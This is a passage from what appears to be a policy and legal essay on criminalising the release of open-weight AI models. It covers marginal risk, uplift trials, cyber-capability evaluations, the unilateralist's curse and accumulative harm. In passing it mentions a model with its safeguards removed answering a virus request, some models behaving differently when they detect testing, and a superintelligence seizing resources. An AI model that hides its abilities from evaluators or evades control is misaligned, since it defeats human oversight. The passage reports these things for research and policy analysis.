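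The Harmful Conduct Principle has more trouble justifying fixed limits. English law has one offence of driving while unfit through drink and another of driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the body. Many drivers over the limit are impaired, and many others don't know whether they are. But Duff and Marshall imagine a woman who knows from tests that this much alcohol does not affect her driving. She puts nobody in danger and takes no chances. They dislike the term "abstract endangerment" because it suggests that she does endanger people, in some abstract way. In their view she does not, so the principle gives no reason to punish her.

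A legislature could stay closer to that principle by making the limit a presumption. In Colorado, for example, a jury may infer from the level of alcohol in a driver's blood that he was impaired. If the driver can present evidence that he was fit to drive, the law punishes only dangerous driving. A release offence could likewise presume that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power is dangerous, and let the developer prove otherwise. This would be fairer to careful developers, but it would turn many trials into arguments between experts about what a model could do, and some developers would publish because they overestimated their chances of winning.

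### From a safety rule to a crime

On Duff and Marshall's view, the woman who drives safely over the alcohol limit still commits a rule-based wrong if the limit is a justified regulation. They argue that limits must bind everyone because milder measures would fail. If the state only urged people to drive safely, careless drivers would ignore it and careful ones would not know how fast was too fast. A legal duty to take care would deal with some careless drivers, but people would still disagree about what it required. Detailed guidelines would tell people what to do, but overconfident drivers would ignore them.

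The same reasoning applies to people whose property or products might help criminals. Duff and Marshall think that citizens may well have a duty not to make it too easy for others to do harm. But people disagree about how much care this duty requires, so a sensible legislature will say exactly who may own a gun and how to store it. A legislature could do the same for AI models by specifying which tests a developer must run, who has to see the results and which results rule out publication. Developers might also have to keep records, which would prevent no harm directly but would make the other rules easier to enforce, as requiring drivers to carry documents does.

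Suppose that a researcher publishes a model without the licence she needs and offers to prove that it is safe. If the wrong lies in breaking the rule rather than in causing danger, her evidence does not answer the charge, and Duff and Marshall would not allow it as a defence. They would still require proof that she was at fault for the breach. She would be guilty if she knew that she had no licence, or was reckless or negligent about whether she had one, and innocent if she reasonably believed that she did.

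The argument depends on the rule being a good one. A rule that officials designed to protect a favoured company would create no duty to obey it. Legislators might also sincerely try to write a good rule and fail, for example by choosing a threshold of computing power that catches large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones. Even a good rule gives legislators a reason to criminalise breaches, but not a decisive one. Germany deals with many regulatory breaches through a separate system of penalties, known as *Ordnungswidrigkeiten*, that does not count as criminal law. Duff and Marshall accept that a system like this may sometimes be the better choice, but say that legislators still have a reason to use the criminal law, because it exists to mark public wrongs.

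### Is a harmless breach wrong?

In *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*, Lee and Sarch test this reasoning with an invented chemist called Rhea, who has decades of experience in disposing of hazardous waste. Her company produces a new waste that causes burns and cancer unless someone treats it properly. Rhea treats it perfectly, to a higher standard than the industry requires, but she hates paperwork and doesn't get the permit. Under American law she could go to prison for up to five years and be fined up to $50,000 for each day of the violation. The researcher with the safe but unlicensed model is in much the same position.

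The American philosopher Douglas Husak doubts that punishing people like Rhea is just. Duff cites him as arguing that rule-based crimes cannot satisfy the wrongfulness constraint. Husak has also suggested that the law should include an offence of this kind only if more than half of those who commit it cause harm or create an unjustified risk. A licence law for AI might fail that test if most unlicensed models were harmless, even if the others could kill thousands of people. Husak does allow for practical necessity. If courts cannot tell a driver who knew the road was clear from one who was merely lucky, he would reluctantly let the law punish both.

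Duff originally replied that a person who breaks a safety rule is arrogant even if his conduct is safe, because he cannot be sure that his judgement is reliable and he claims a right to decide for himself that he would not give to others. Ferzan answers that people sometimes do know, as an expert diver may know that a "no diving" sign is not meant for someone with her skill. Duff later accepted this. Ferzan adds that the prosecutor has not charged the person with arrogance. Duff and Marshall later avoid the first objection by arguing that the safe driver has a duty to share the burden of the rule even if she is right about her driving.

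Simester and von Hirsch offer several reasons why safe drivers should obey a speed limit, and Ferzan disputes all of them. They say legislators have to choose between a rule that covers too many people and one that covers too few. She replies that a court can still let a driver off once it knows he was safe. They also say drivers are likely to misjudge what is safe, but she sees this as no reason to punish a driver who judged correctly. They say it is selfish to benefit from other people's obedience while exempting oneself. She replies that this assumes the law should apply to the safe driver, which is the point in dispute, and that selfishness is a different offence from speeding.

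Their main argument is that other drivers rely on the limit, so breaking it is dangerous even when an expert does it. Ferzan thinks this is true only of some rules and some breaches. Driving at 100 miles an hour among other cars may weaken the speed limit for everyone, but running a red light at noon with nobody in sight doesn't have that effect on the rule. Unlicensed releases probably vary in the same way. If a leading company openly ignored the licence rule, its competitors might feel they had to do the same, however safe its own model was. A student who uploaded a harmless model that nobody noticed would not put that pressure on anyone.

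Another dispute is about what makes breaking a rule wrong. Simester holds that conduct is wrongful if the reasons against it defeat the reasons in favour. A justified rule can change this balance by adding reasons to obey, for instance because everyone is safer if they all follow the same procedure. On this view, the researcher acts wrongly in not applying for a licence if applying would have taken a week and caused her some annoyance. She might not be acting wrongly if hospitals needed her model that night to stop an attack already in progress.

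In *The Wrongfulness Constraint in Criminalisation* (2014), Du Bois-Pedain objected that this test is too broad because it could also condemn conduct that is merely foolish. She argued that the test should be whether the person commits a wrong that concerns others. James Edwards and Simester rejected her restriction in their reply, *Wrongfulness and Prohibitions* (2014). The disagreement matters less for a licence rule than for a law against harming oneself, because the reasons for a licence rule already concern other people's safety. Neither view makes every harmless breach wrong, and both leave open whether the rule gave this researcher a strong enough reason to obey.

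Cornford draws a more radical conclusion in *Rethinking the wrongness constraint on criminalisation* (2017). He agrees that it is normally impermissible to criminalise conduct that is not wrongful, since the law would condemn and punish people who do not deserve it. But he thinks that strong enough reasons can override this objection, and that some laws that cover too much conduct are realistic examples. A state that followed him could convict Rhea while admitting that she had done nothing wrong, which is more candid than calling her selfish.

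Duff has since conceded part of the objection. In *The Realm of Criminal Law* (2018), he accepts that some people will break a justified rule without doing wrong, and suggests that judges or prosecutors should drop such cases under a provision like the one in the Model Penal Code. The rule's wording would stay strict, so nobody could count on an exemption. But a judge would then have to decide whether the researcher's model had threatened anyone, and a licence rule is meant to keep that question out of court. Legislators could reduce the injustice more simply by setting a low maximum penalty for lacking a licence. A modest fine would suit someone who had refused to share a fair burden, but the five years that Rhea faces would be disproportionate.

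## How much danger does one release add?

Marginal risk is the risk with a release minus the risk there would have been without it. With R for the chance of an attack over some period, the formula is:

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without the release)

If hospitals face a 5 per cent chance of a crippling cyberattack this year, and releasing D's model would raise it to 6 per cent, the release adds 1 percentage point. If attacks could differ in size, R should be the expected harm, such as the expected number of deaths.

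Both harm principles depend on this figure. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, stopping D alone could achieve a reduction of at most 1 point, because a ban cannot prevent attacks that would have happened without the release. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, D must have created a danger, and it is hard to say that D did so if everyone could already download an equally capable model. If a rival was only about to publish one, measurement cannot settle whether that excuses D, because that is a moral question.

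### What to compare a release with

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon used an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed, told it he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make a virus. The model answered, but the answer may have been wrong, and even a correct answer would add little danger if people could already find it with a search engine.

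In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a systematic way to make such comparisons. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of how much risk publishing the weights would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found too little evidence to estimate the added risk.

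NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar conclusion a few months later. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if open weights add to the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from models whose weights are already public. NTIA warned that it is unwise to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. Part of the difficulty was that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for withholding a model may arrive after anyone can download it.

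Measurements have improved since then, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Some of these researchers work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes leading open models, so they are admitting a weakness in their own industry's tests.

### Help for beginners in a laboratory

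An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

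Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and its members tended to get further before they failed. Because so few people had finished, the researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

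The trial was too small to show which. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish. At the completion rate they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

They also warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants were beginners who may not have known how to use them most effectively. But the trial made the task easier in one respect, because it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory that a real novice would have to build.

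Models look more alarming in written tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the best models up to 60 per cent above its human-expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. But answering an expert's question is different from guiding a beginner through practical work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A legislature that relied on written tests could easily overestimate how much a model helps a novice.

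Even a larger trial of this design would not measure how much risk publishing a model's weights adds, because Hong and colleagues compared closed AI models with the internet. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who had the new open model with people who had everything else already available, including closed models with working safeguards.

### How far open models trail closed ones

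If a developer publishes the weights of the world's most capable model, the added danger depends partly on how soon other open models would have caught up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates this delay for cyberattacks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take a specialist with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

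AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network, an exercise it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. Overall, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results are weak evidence about well-guarded targets. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

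The research organisation Epoch AI measures general ability by combining many tests. It found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter definition of catching up. The real gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. On Epoch's separate index for cyber ability, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

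A test in November suggested a smaller difference. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report of a *WIRED* story, the testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives, and an OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved 81 per cent. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. However, Vals used only two scenarios, and DeepSeek fell further behind on the harder one.

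If the lag stays the same while closed models improve, each new open model will still be more dangerous than the last. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that two OpenAI models took over a much better protected network in every completed run. AISI had switched off their safeguards, as anyone could do with open weights. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). So there is good evidence of what the models can do alone in a simulation, but not of how much more damage a criminal gang could do with one.

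### Bringing an attack forward

Suppose that publishing a model's weights creates a 2 per cent chance of a grave attack each year, and that an equally capable open model would appear four months later anyway. The release adds that risk only for the four months:

2% × 4/12 ≈ 0.67 percentage points

After that, attackers would have had the same ability with or without D. If the equal model took seven months to appear, the release would add about 1.17 points.

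The delay may be much shorter for a developer that is only slightly ahead of other open developers. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 at the end of July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before the planned release, including on whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Aspen Digital reports that they rated it above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models. On that timetable, the release of GLM-5.2 made its abilities openly available at most two months earlier than they would otherwise have been. At 2 per cent a year, that is about 0.33 percentage points.

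In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. He expected more cyberattacks, but thought the release would speed up existing trends rather than create a new kind of danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considers about as capable as Mythos, had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. Then in October software companies disclosed a large number of serious flaws, and reports of hacking increased. Lambert largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

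Neither month is strong evidence about rare disasters. An attack with a 2 per cent chance each year has less than a 0.2 per cent chance in any one month, so a month without one is likely even if the danger is real. A large number of disclosed flaws may partly be good news, because companies often disclose flaws to fix them.

The calculation above also assumes that the risk is the same in every month. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Suppose hospitals would finish their repairs in four months, and the yearly chance of an attack with D's model is 6 per cent before the repairs and 2 per cent afterwards. If D publishes at once, the release adds 6% × 4/12, or 2 percentage points, which is three times the original estimate.

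Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that debating restrictions on one closed model had little point when open models had nearly caught up. That conclusion is too hasty if hospitals would use the months before open models catch up to prepare, though it is more convincing if they would do nothing until the attacks began.

Legislators also need a different comparison from D's, because a ban would apply to D's rivals too. If D alone holds back, its rivals carry on and an equal model appears in four months. A ban that kept every such model off the internet for three years would prevent almost 6 percentage points of risk, but if foreign developers ignored it, it might cause only a short delay. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

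### Help for defenders

Open models also help people prevent attacks. A hospital can run one on its own computers to look for flaws without sending patients' records to another company, and can adapt it to old or unusual equipment. Lambert says Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser that could let a malicious website steal a visitor's files. That discovery could help a criminal exploit the flaw or help the browser's makers fix it.

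These benefits belong in the same calculation as the risk. Suppose hospitals already face a 10 per cent yearly chance of a grave attack by other means, and that getting D's model four months early lets them cut that chance by a tenth during those months. The release then prevents 10% × 1/10 × 4/12, or about 0.33 percentage points, which is half of the 0.67 points it adds. If the hospitals could cut the existing risk by a fifth, the benefit would cancel the added danger.

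Nobody has good figures for this calculation, which should also leave out any benefit that defenders could get from a closed model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American firms in April 2026. Mediafax reproduces a social-media post about a paper on the results. According to the post, the 13 firms disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws after they got the model when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40 per cent more when compared with 26 large firms from outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. But if even the smaller figure is roughly right, some defenders can benefit greatly while the weights stay private. A small hospital that Anthropic did not choose would benefit only when its suppliers repaired the software it uses.

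Z.ai said GLM-5.3 could be used for both attack and defence, so it released the model in stages. It first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start, but how much it helped depended on how quickly they could act and on which partners Z.ai had selected.

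### A line that developers can know in advance

Marginal risk is a poor test for a court to apply directly, because developers need to know in advance which releases are illegal, and marginal risk depends on what rivals are about to publish and how quickly hospitals repair their systems. Uploading a model might be a crime in February but lawful in April if a rival published an equally capable one in March. Tse and colleagues accept this kind of variation in their framework, where the acceptable level of capability depends on how well society could withstand an attack at the time. A safety team can work with such a judgement, but a criminal statute needs a more definite standard.

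President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) defined a dangerous model, and NTIA reproduces the definition. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. One example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to making biological and other weapons. A model could qualify whether or not it had safeguards. The order used the definition for purposes such as reporting and study. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

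The definition would have worked badly in a criminal court. Its parameter limit is easy to check, but NTIA noted that newer, smaller models sometimes match much larger older ones, so a developer could stay under the limit with a dangerous model. The wording about non-experts is closer to what legislators care about but much harder to apply. Hong and colleagues tested 153 people over eight weeks and still could not tell whether the models helped a lot, a little or not at all, so a jury could hardly be sure that those models had "substantially" lowered a barrier.

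A legislature could instead name a test and a score that developers could check before publishing. It would then have to specify the test conditions in detail. On its short tasks, AISI stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the well-protected network used 73.1 million. A developer who applied the 2.5 million limit to that network could truthfully report that the model had failed.

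The statute would also have to specify whether to test the model as its developer made it or as others might modify it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open weights by what a well-resourced person could get out of them with further training. This is sensible, since D cannot stop U from retraining the model. But a developer cannot try every possible modification, so a fair law would specify how much retraining to attempt. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently in real use.

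Legislatures have no agreed standard to copy. Tse and colleagues say nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open weights, and Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. American developers could not easily ask the government whether a model was too dangerous to release either. According to MacCarthy, the voluntary safety reviews the Trump administration was running in August 2026 apparently excluded open-weight models.

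Officials could use estimates of marginal risk to choose the line, and publish it as a list of tests and scores. A court would then decide only whether the model was over the line on the day the developer published it. But officials would need to revise the list often. If open models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones, a list revised only once a year could forbid developers to publish abilities that anyone could already download from abroad.

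## How do many acts add up to a large harm?

Twenty developers may each take a small risk and together make a disaster likely. Like the fraudsters in the many-actors case, each could say, often correctly, that its own decision made little difference. But acts combine in different ways, which affects how much it helps to stop one actor rather than all of them.

Three structures cover most cases:

- One act is enough. If any one of several developers publishes the weights of a dangerous model, attackers everywhere can get it.
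- Each act adds a little. Each person who uses AI to impersonate a bank makes the total losses slightly larger.
- Harm begins past a threshold. The volunteers who maintain a free program can cope with a few worthless bug reports a week, but if machines write hundreds, the volunteers may stop reading reports altogether.

Cumulative harm is serious harm from many acts, none of which does serious harm alone. Impersonation and worthless bug reports can cause it. Publishing a dangerous model is different because a single release could lead to a catastrophe, although a catastrophe becomes more likely as more developers publish such models.

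### When one act is enough

Let p be the chance that a developer publishes a dangerous model in a given year, and n the number of developers who could do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5 per cent, the total chance rises quickly as the number of developers grows, while removing any one of them makes less difference.

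| Developers | Chance of at least one release | Reduction if one developer drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 points |
| 5 | 23% | 4 points |
| 20 | 64% | 2 points |

One of the 20 developers affects whether a release happens in a given year only if it publishes and the other 19 do not. The chance of this is 5% × 0.95^19, or about 1.9 per cent. Legislators who added up this figure for all 20 developers would get 38 per cent, well short of the 64 per cent chance that at least one publishes. The missing 26 percentage points come from years in which two or more developers publish, when no single developer could have prevented a release by holding back. A rule that cut every developer's chance of publishing from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce the chance of a release from 64 per cent to 18 per cent.

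The formula can mislead if the developers' decisions are linked. If all 20 relied on the same faulty safety test, they might all publish in one year out of 20 and not at all in the other years. The chance of a release would then be 5 per cent a year, however many developers there were.

Even if every developer means well, the most optimistic one decides for all of them whether a capability is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each member of a group can take an action, and all care only about the common good. Their estimates of the action's value are right on average but contain random errors. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who thinks it is beneficial.

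In one example, an action does 1 unit of net harm, and the errors in people's estimates of its value have a standard deviation of 1 unit. A person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with five it is about 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues think something similar happened in Australia, where hardly any wild rabbits lived before 1859, although many people could have introduced them. Then Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, decided that a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

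A developer can correct for the curse by asking how far it would trust its estimate if every other developer had decided against publishing. The right amount of caution depends on the size of the group. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each member should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 units in a group of two, or above 1 unit in a group of four. The group could also take a majority vote. Even letting one member decide for everyone would help, including a member chosen for an arbitrary trait such as height, because one person's errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced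 guidelines.

A licensing law can have the same effect by letting one body decide for all developers. But if 20 countries license models separately, the most permissive country decides instead of the most optimistic company. If several agencies must all approve a release, however, the most pessimistic one decides, and useful models may stay private.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Much scientific progress also came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues respond that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes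 their concession central to its case against the principle. But the good done by leakers and dissident scientists is weak evidence about publishing a dangerous model, which nobody can take back if the optimist turns out to be wrong.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that whether the unilateralist's curse is a problem for a group depends on how its members reason. This is fair, since developers who took their rivals' reluctance to publish as evidence against publishing would publish less often. But the model also leaves out self-interest by assuming that agents are well-meaning. A company that expects a release to bring customers or prestige has a reason to publish even if it is pessimistic about the public benefit, so real companies may behave worse than the agents in the model.

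### When small acts accumulate

If 10,000 people each use an AI tool to steal $100, they take $1 million between them, and stopping one thief saves $100. The losses add up this way because each theft harms its victim whatever the other thieves do. Damage to public trust is harder to divide among the people who cause it. A million fake bank messages might make people ignore genuine warnings about their accounts, even though no single message would have that effect.

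Only the loss of trust is an accumulative harm in Feinberg's sense. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, explains the term as a harm to someone that many people's actions cause together, although no single person's action is enough to cause it. In his example, no single car emits enough exhaust to make anyone ill, but all the cars in a city may do so.

Feinberg discussed pollution of this kind in chapter 6 of *Harm to Others*. A state can hardly ban driving, and nobody can tell whether one car's exhaust is excessive without knowing how much the other cars emit. He therefore thought legislators had to decide how much pollution to allow in total and divide it among the polluters. A factory that exceeds its allowance acts wrongly because it takes more than its share, even if its extra smoke makes nobody ill. Duff and Marshall's account of rule-based wrongs is similar, because it also relies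 on a justified rule to determine what each person owes the others.

An allowance makes sense for acts that are useful in moderation. For example, a website could limit how many bug reports each account may send in a week rather than ban them, because some reports are valuable. An allowance makes no sense for fraud, because even one fraudulent email is wrong.

Kernohan argues that rights cannot justify protecting people from accumulative harms that are also public, such as air pollution, which affects everyone who shares the air. On Hart's will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, as a lender can insist on repayment or forgive the debt. But one resident cannot sensibly release a factory from its duty to keep the air clean when her neighbours breathe the same air. On the interest theories of David Lyons and Joseph Raz, rights protect people's interests. One driver's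 exhaust barely affects a resident's interest in her health, so it is hard to see how that interest could give her a right against him in particular. Kernohan concludes that regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead of protecting their rights.

If he is right, Feinberg has a problem, because his definition of harm requires a wrong to the victim, and he understood a wrong as a violation of the victim's rights. If no driver has violated a resident's rights, then no one has harmed her in this sense, even though the smog has made her ill. An allowance system could give her a right that drivers keep to their limits, but that right comes from the regulation, so it cannot explain why the regulation was needed. The Harm Prevention Principle avoids this problem if "harm" means only a setback to someone's interests, because legislators can then count everyone's illness without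 asking whose exhaust caused it.

A resident might also have a right against the state. *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Canato, 2025) cites *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a state must prevent foreseeable harm from environmental risks of this kind. This duty gives a government a reason to regulate polluters even if no single polluter has violated anyone's rights, but the case does not show that any polluter deserves a conviction.

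### When harm begins past a threshold

The curl project maintains free data-transfer software that many other programs use. For years it paid people who found security flaws in its code. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 because too many of the reports were worthless. He blamed AI for much of the increase in such reports. No sender could have ended the payments with a single report, and some may have believed what a chatbot told them about the code.

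A smaller project might have volunteers who can check 20 reports a week. If they receive 15, and most are worthless, they lose some evenings but still find the real flaws. If they receive 200, a genuine warning may go unread for months, and a criminal may find the flaw first. Stopping one sender would then achieve almost nothing, but stopping 180 would let the volunteers read everything again. By contrast, stopping half of the thieves who each take $100 saves half the money.

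Real cases often mix these structures. Each worthless report wastes a little of someone's time, and enough of them break the system. Spreading a fraud tool may combine all three. The first public copy gives criminals something they did not have, each fraud they commit adds to the losses, and people may eventually stop responding to their banks.

### Catastrophes with many contributors

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers inventions that could devastate civilisation. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or cutting global output by more than half for over a decade. He assumes that states have a limited ability to stop individuals in advance or to cooperate with one another, and that people's motives vary widely. He sorts the dangers into four types.

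In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction is so easy that a few people with unusual motives will bring it about. Bostrom imagines that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person could probably not destroy civilisation this way, but hundreds might each destroy a city. The harm therefore adds up over many acts, although each bomb does vastly more harm than a fraudulent email. He also imagines a biological weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make and can kill billions from a single point of release, so one act is enough.

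In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people have ordinary reasons, such as money or convenience, to do something slightly damaging, and their combined actions devastate civilisation. Bostrom's example is a much worse version of global warming. He suggests that temperatures might barely change at first and then rise sharply, so the harm can come from crossing a threshold as well as from steady accumulation. Mass fraud has the same structure on a far smaller scale.

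Bostrom's other types do not depend on a large number of actors. Type-2a covers powerful actors with a strong incentive to do great damage, such as two nuclear states that can each win by striking first. Type-0 covers inventions that cause a disaster by accident because people misjudged the risk, so even good coordination would not have stopped them. The 20 developers do not clearly fit any type. Attackers who use a published model may create a Type-1 vulnerability, but the developer who released the model may mean well. The release may not be a Type-0 accident either, because most of the developers might have chosen to keep the model private if they had voted.

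The difference in motives affects whom criminal law can deter. A moderate fine might prevent most of a Type-2b harm, because the people who cause it usually want money or convenience and can be persuaded to get them in other ways. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to destroy a city at great harm to himself. A state facing a Type-1 vulnerability therefore has more reason to deter suppliers, who usually have ordinary motives and something to lose.

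*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues a badly chosen goal and seizes whatever resources it needs. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

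She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Each earlier harm makes the next one harder to contain, so together they do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

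This scenario combines steady accumulation with a threshold, and it makes any one contribution very hard to measure. A fake video that did little harm in 2030 may matter much more in 2040, when the power fails and people do not believe official advice. The video's maker could not have foreseen this in any detail.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is much more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is stronger evidence that a crisis can spread quickly than that society cannot recover from one. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that this is a reason to develop better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, alongside central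 control of the most advanced AI. Her account is a reason to look for dangerous combinations, but it does not estimate how likely a collapse is or where the threshold lies.

The decisive hypothesis covers fewer cases than the structure in which one act is enough to cause a large harm. D's release could lead directly to one terrible attack without any AI system escaping human control, and an attack on a hospital chain would be grave but would not threaten humanity's survival.

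### Does one act make a difference?

The Harm Prevention Principle does not require each act to make a difference, because a ban may prevent a great deal of harm even if each offender adds almost nothing to it. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, though, a contributor can object that his own act was neither harmful nor dangerous.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer presses a button a thousand times, and although no single press makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in agony. The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button only once, which turns up all thousand machines by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

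Parfit thought it absurd to say that the torturers no longer did wrong. One of his principles is that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If 500 people each post a copy of the same fraud tool, all of them could be acting wrongly under this principle, even though deleting one copy would stop no fraud. Parfit limited the group to the smallest whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so someone whose copy was too damaged to run would not belong to it.

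Parfit also argued that people can harm others imperceptibly, since a pain can become slightly less bad without the sufferer noticing. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted his conclusion but found his arguments for it highly questionable, partly because he treated pain as the standard example of harm. Other harms do not depend on feelings. Someone who loses one cent to a hidden bank charge is poorer whether or not she notices. Losing trust in her bank is a harm that depends partly on feelings, because trust affects what she does as well as how she feels.

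Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to answer the objection by looking only at the likely results of each person's own act. He is defending consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. He doubts that a group's duty would settle what an individual should do when it conflicted with the individual's own duties. He also rejects giving each person an equal share of the credit or blame for the total result. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each person's share is 5 lives. The fifth person could then claim to do more good by joining in, where he isn't needed, than by leaving to save someone else who would otherwise die.

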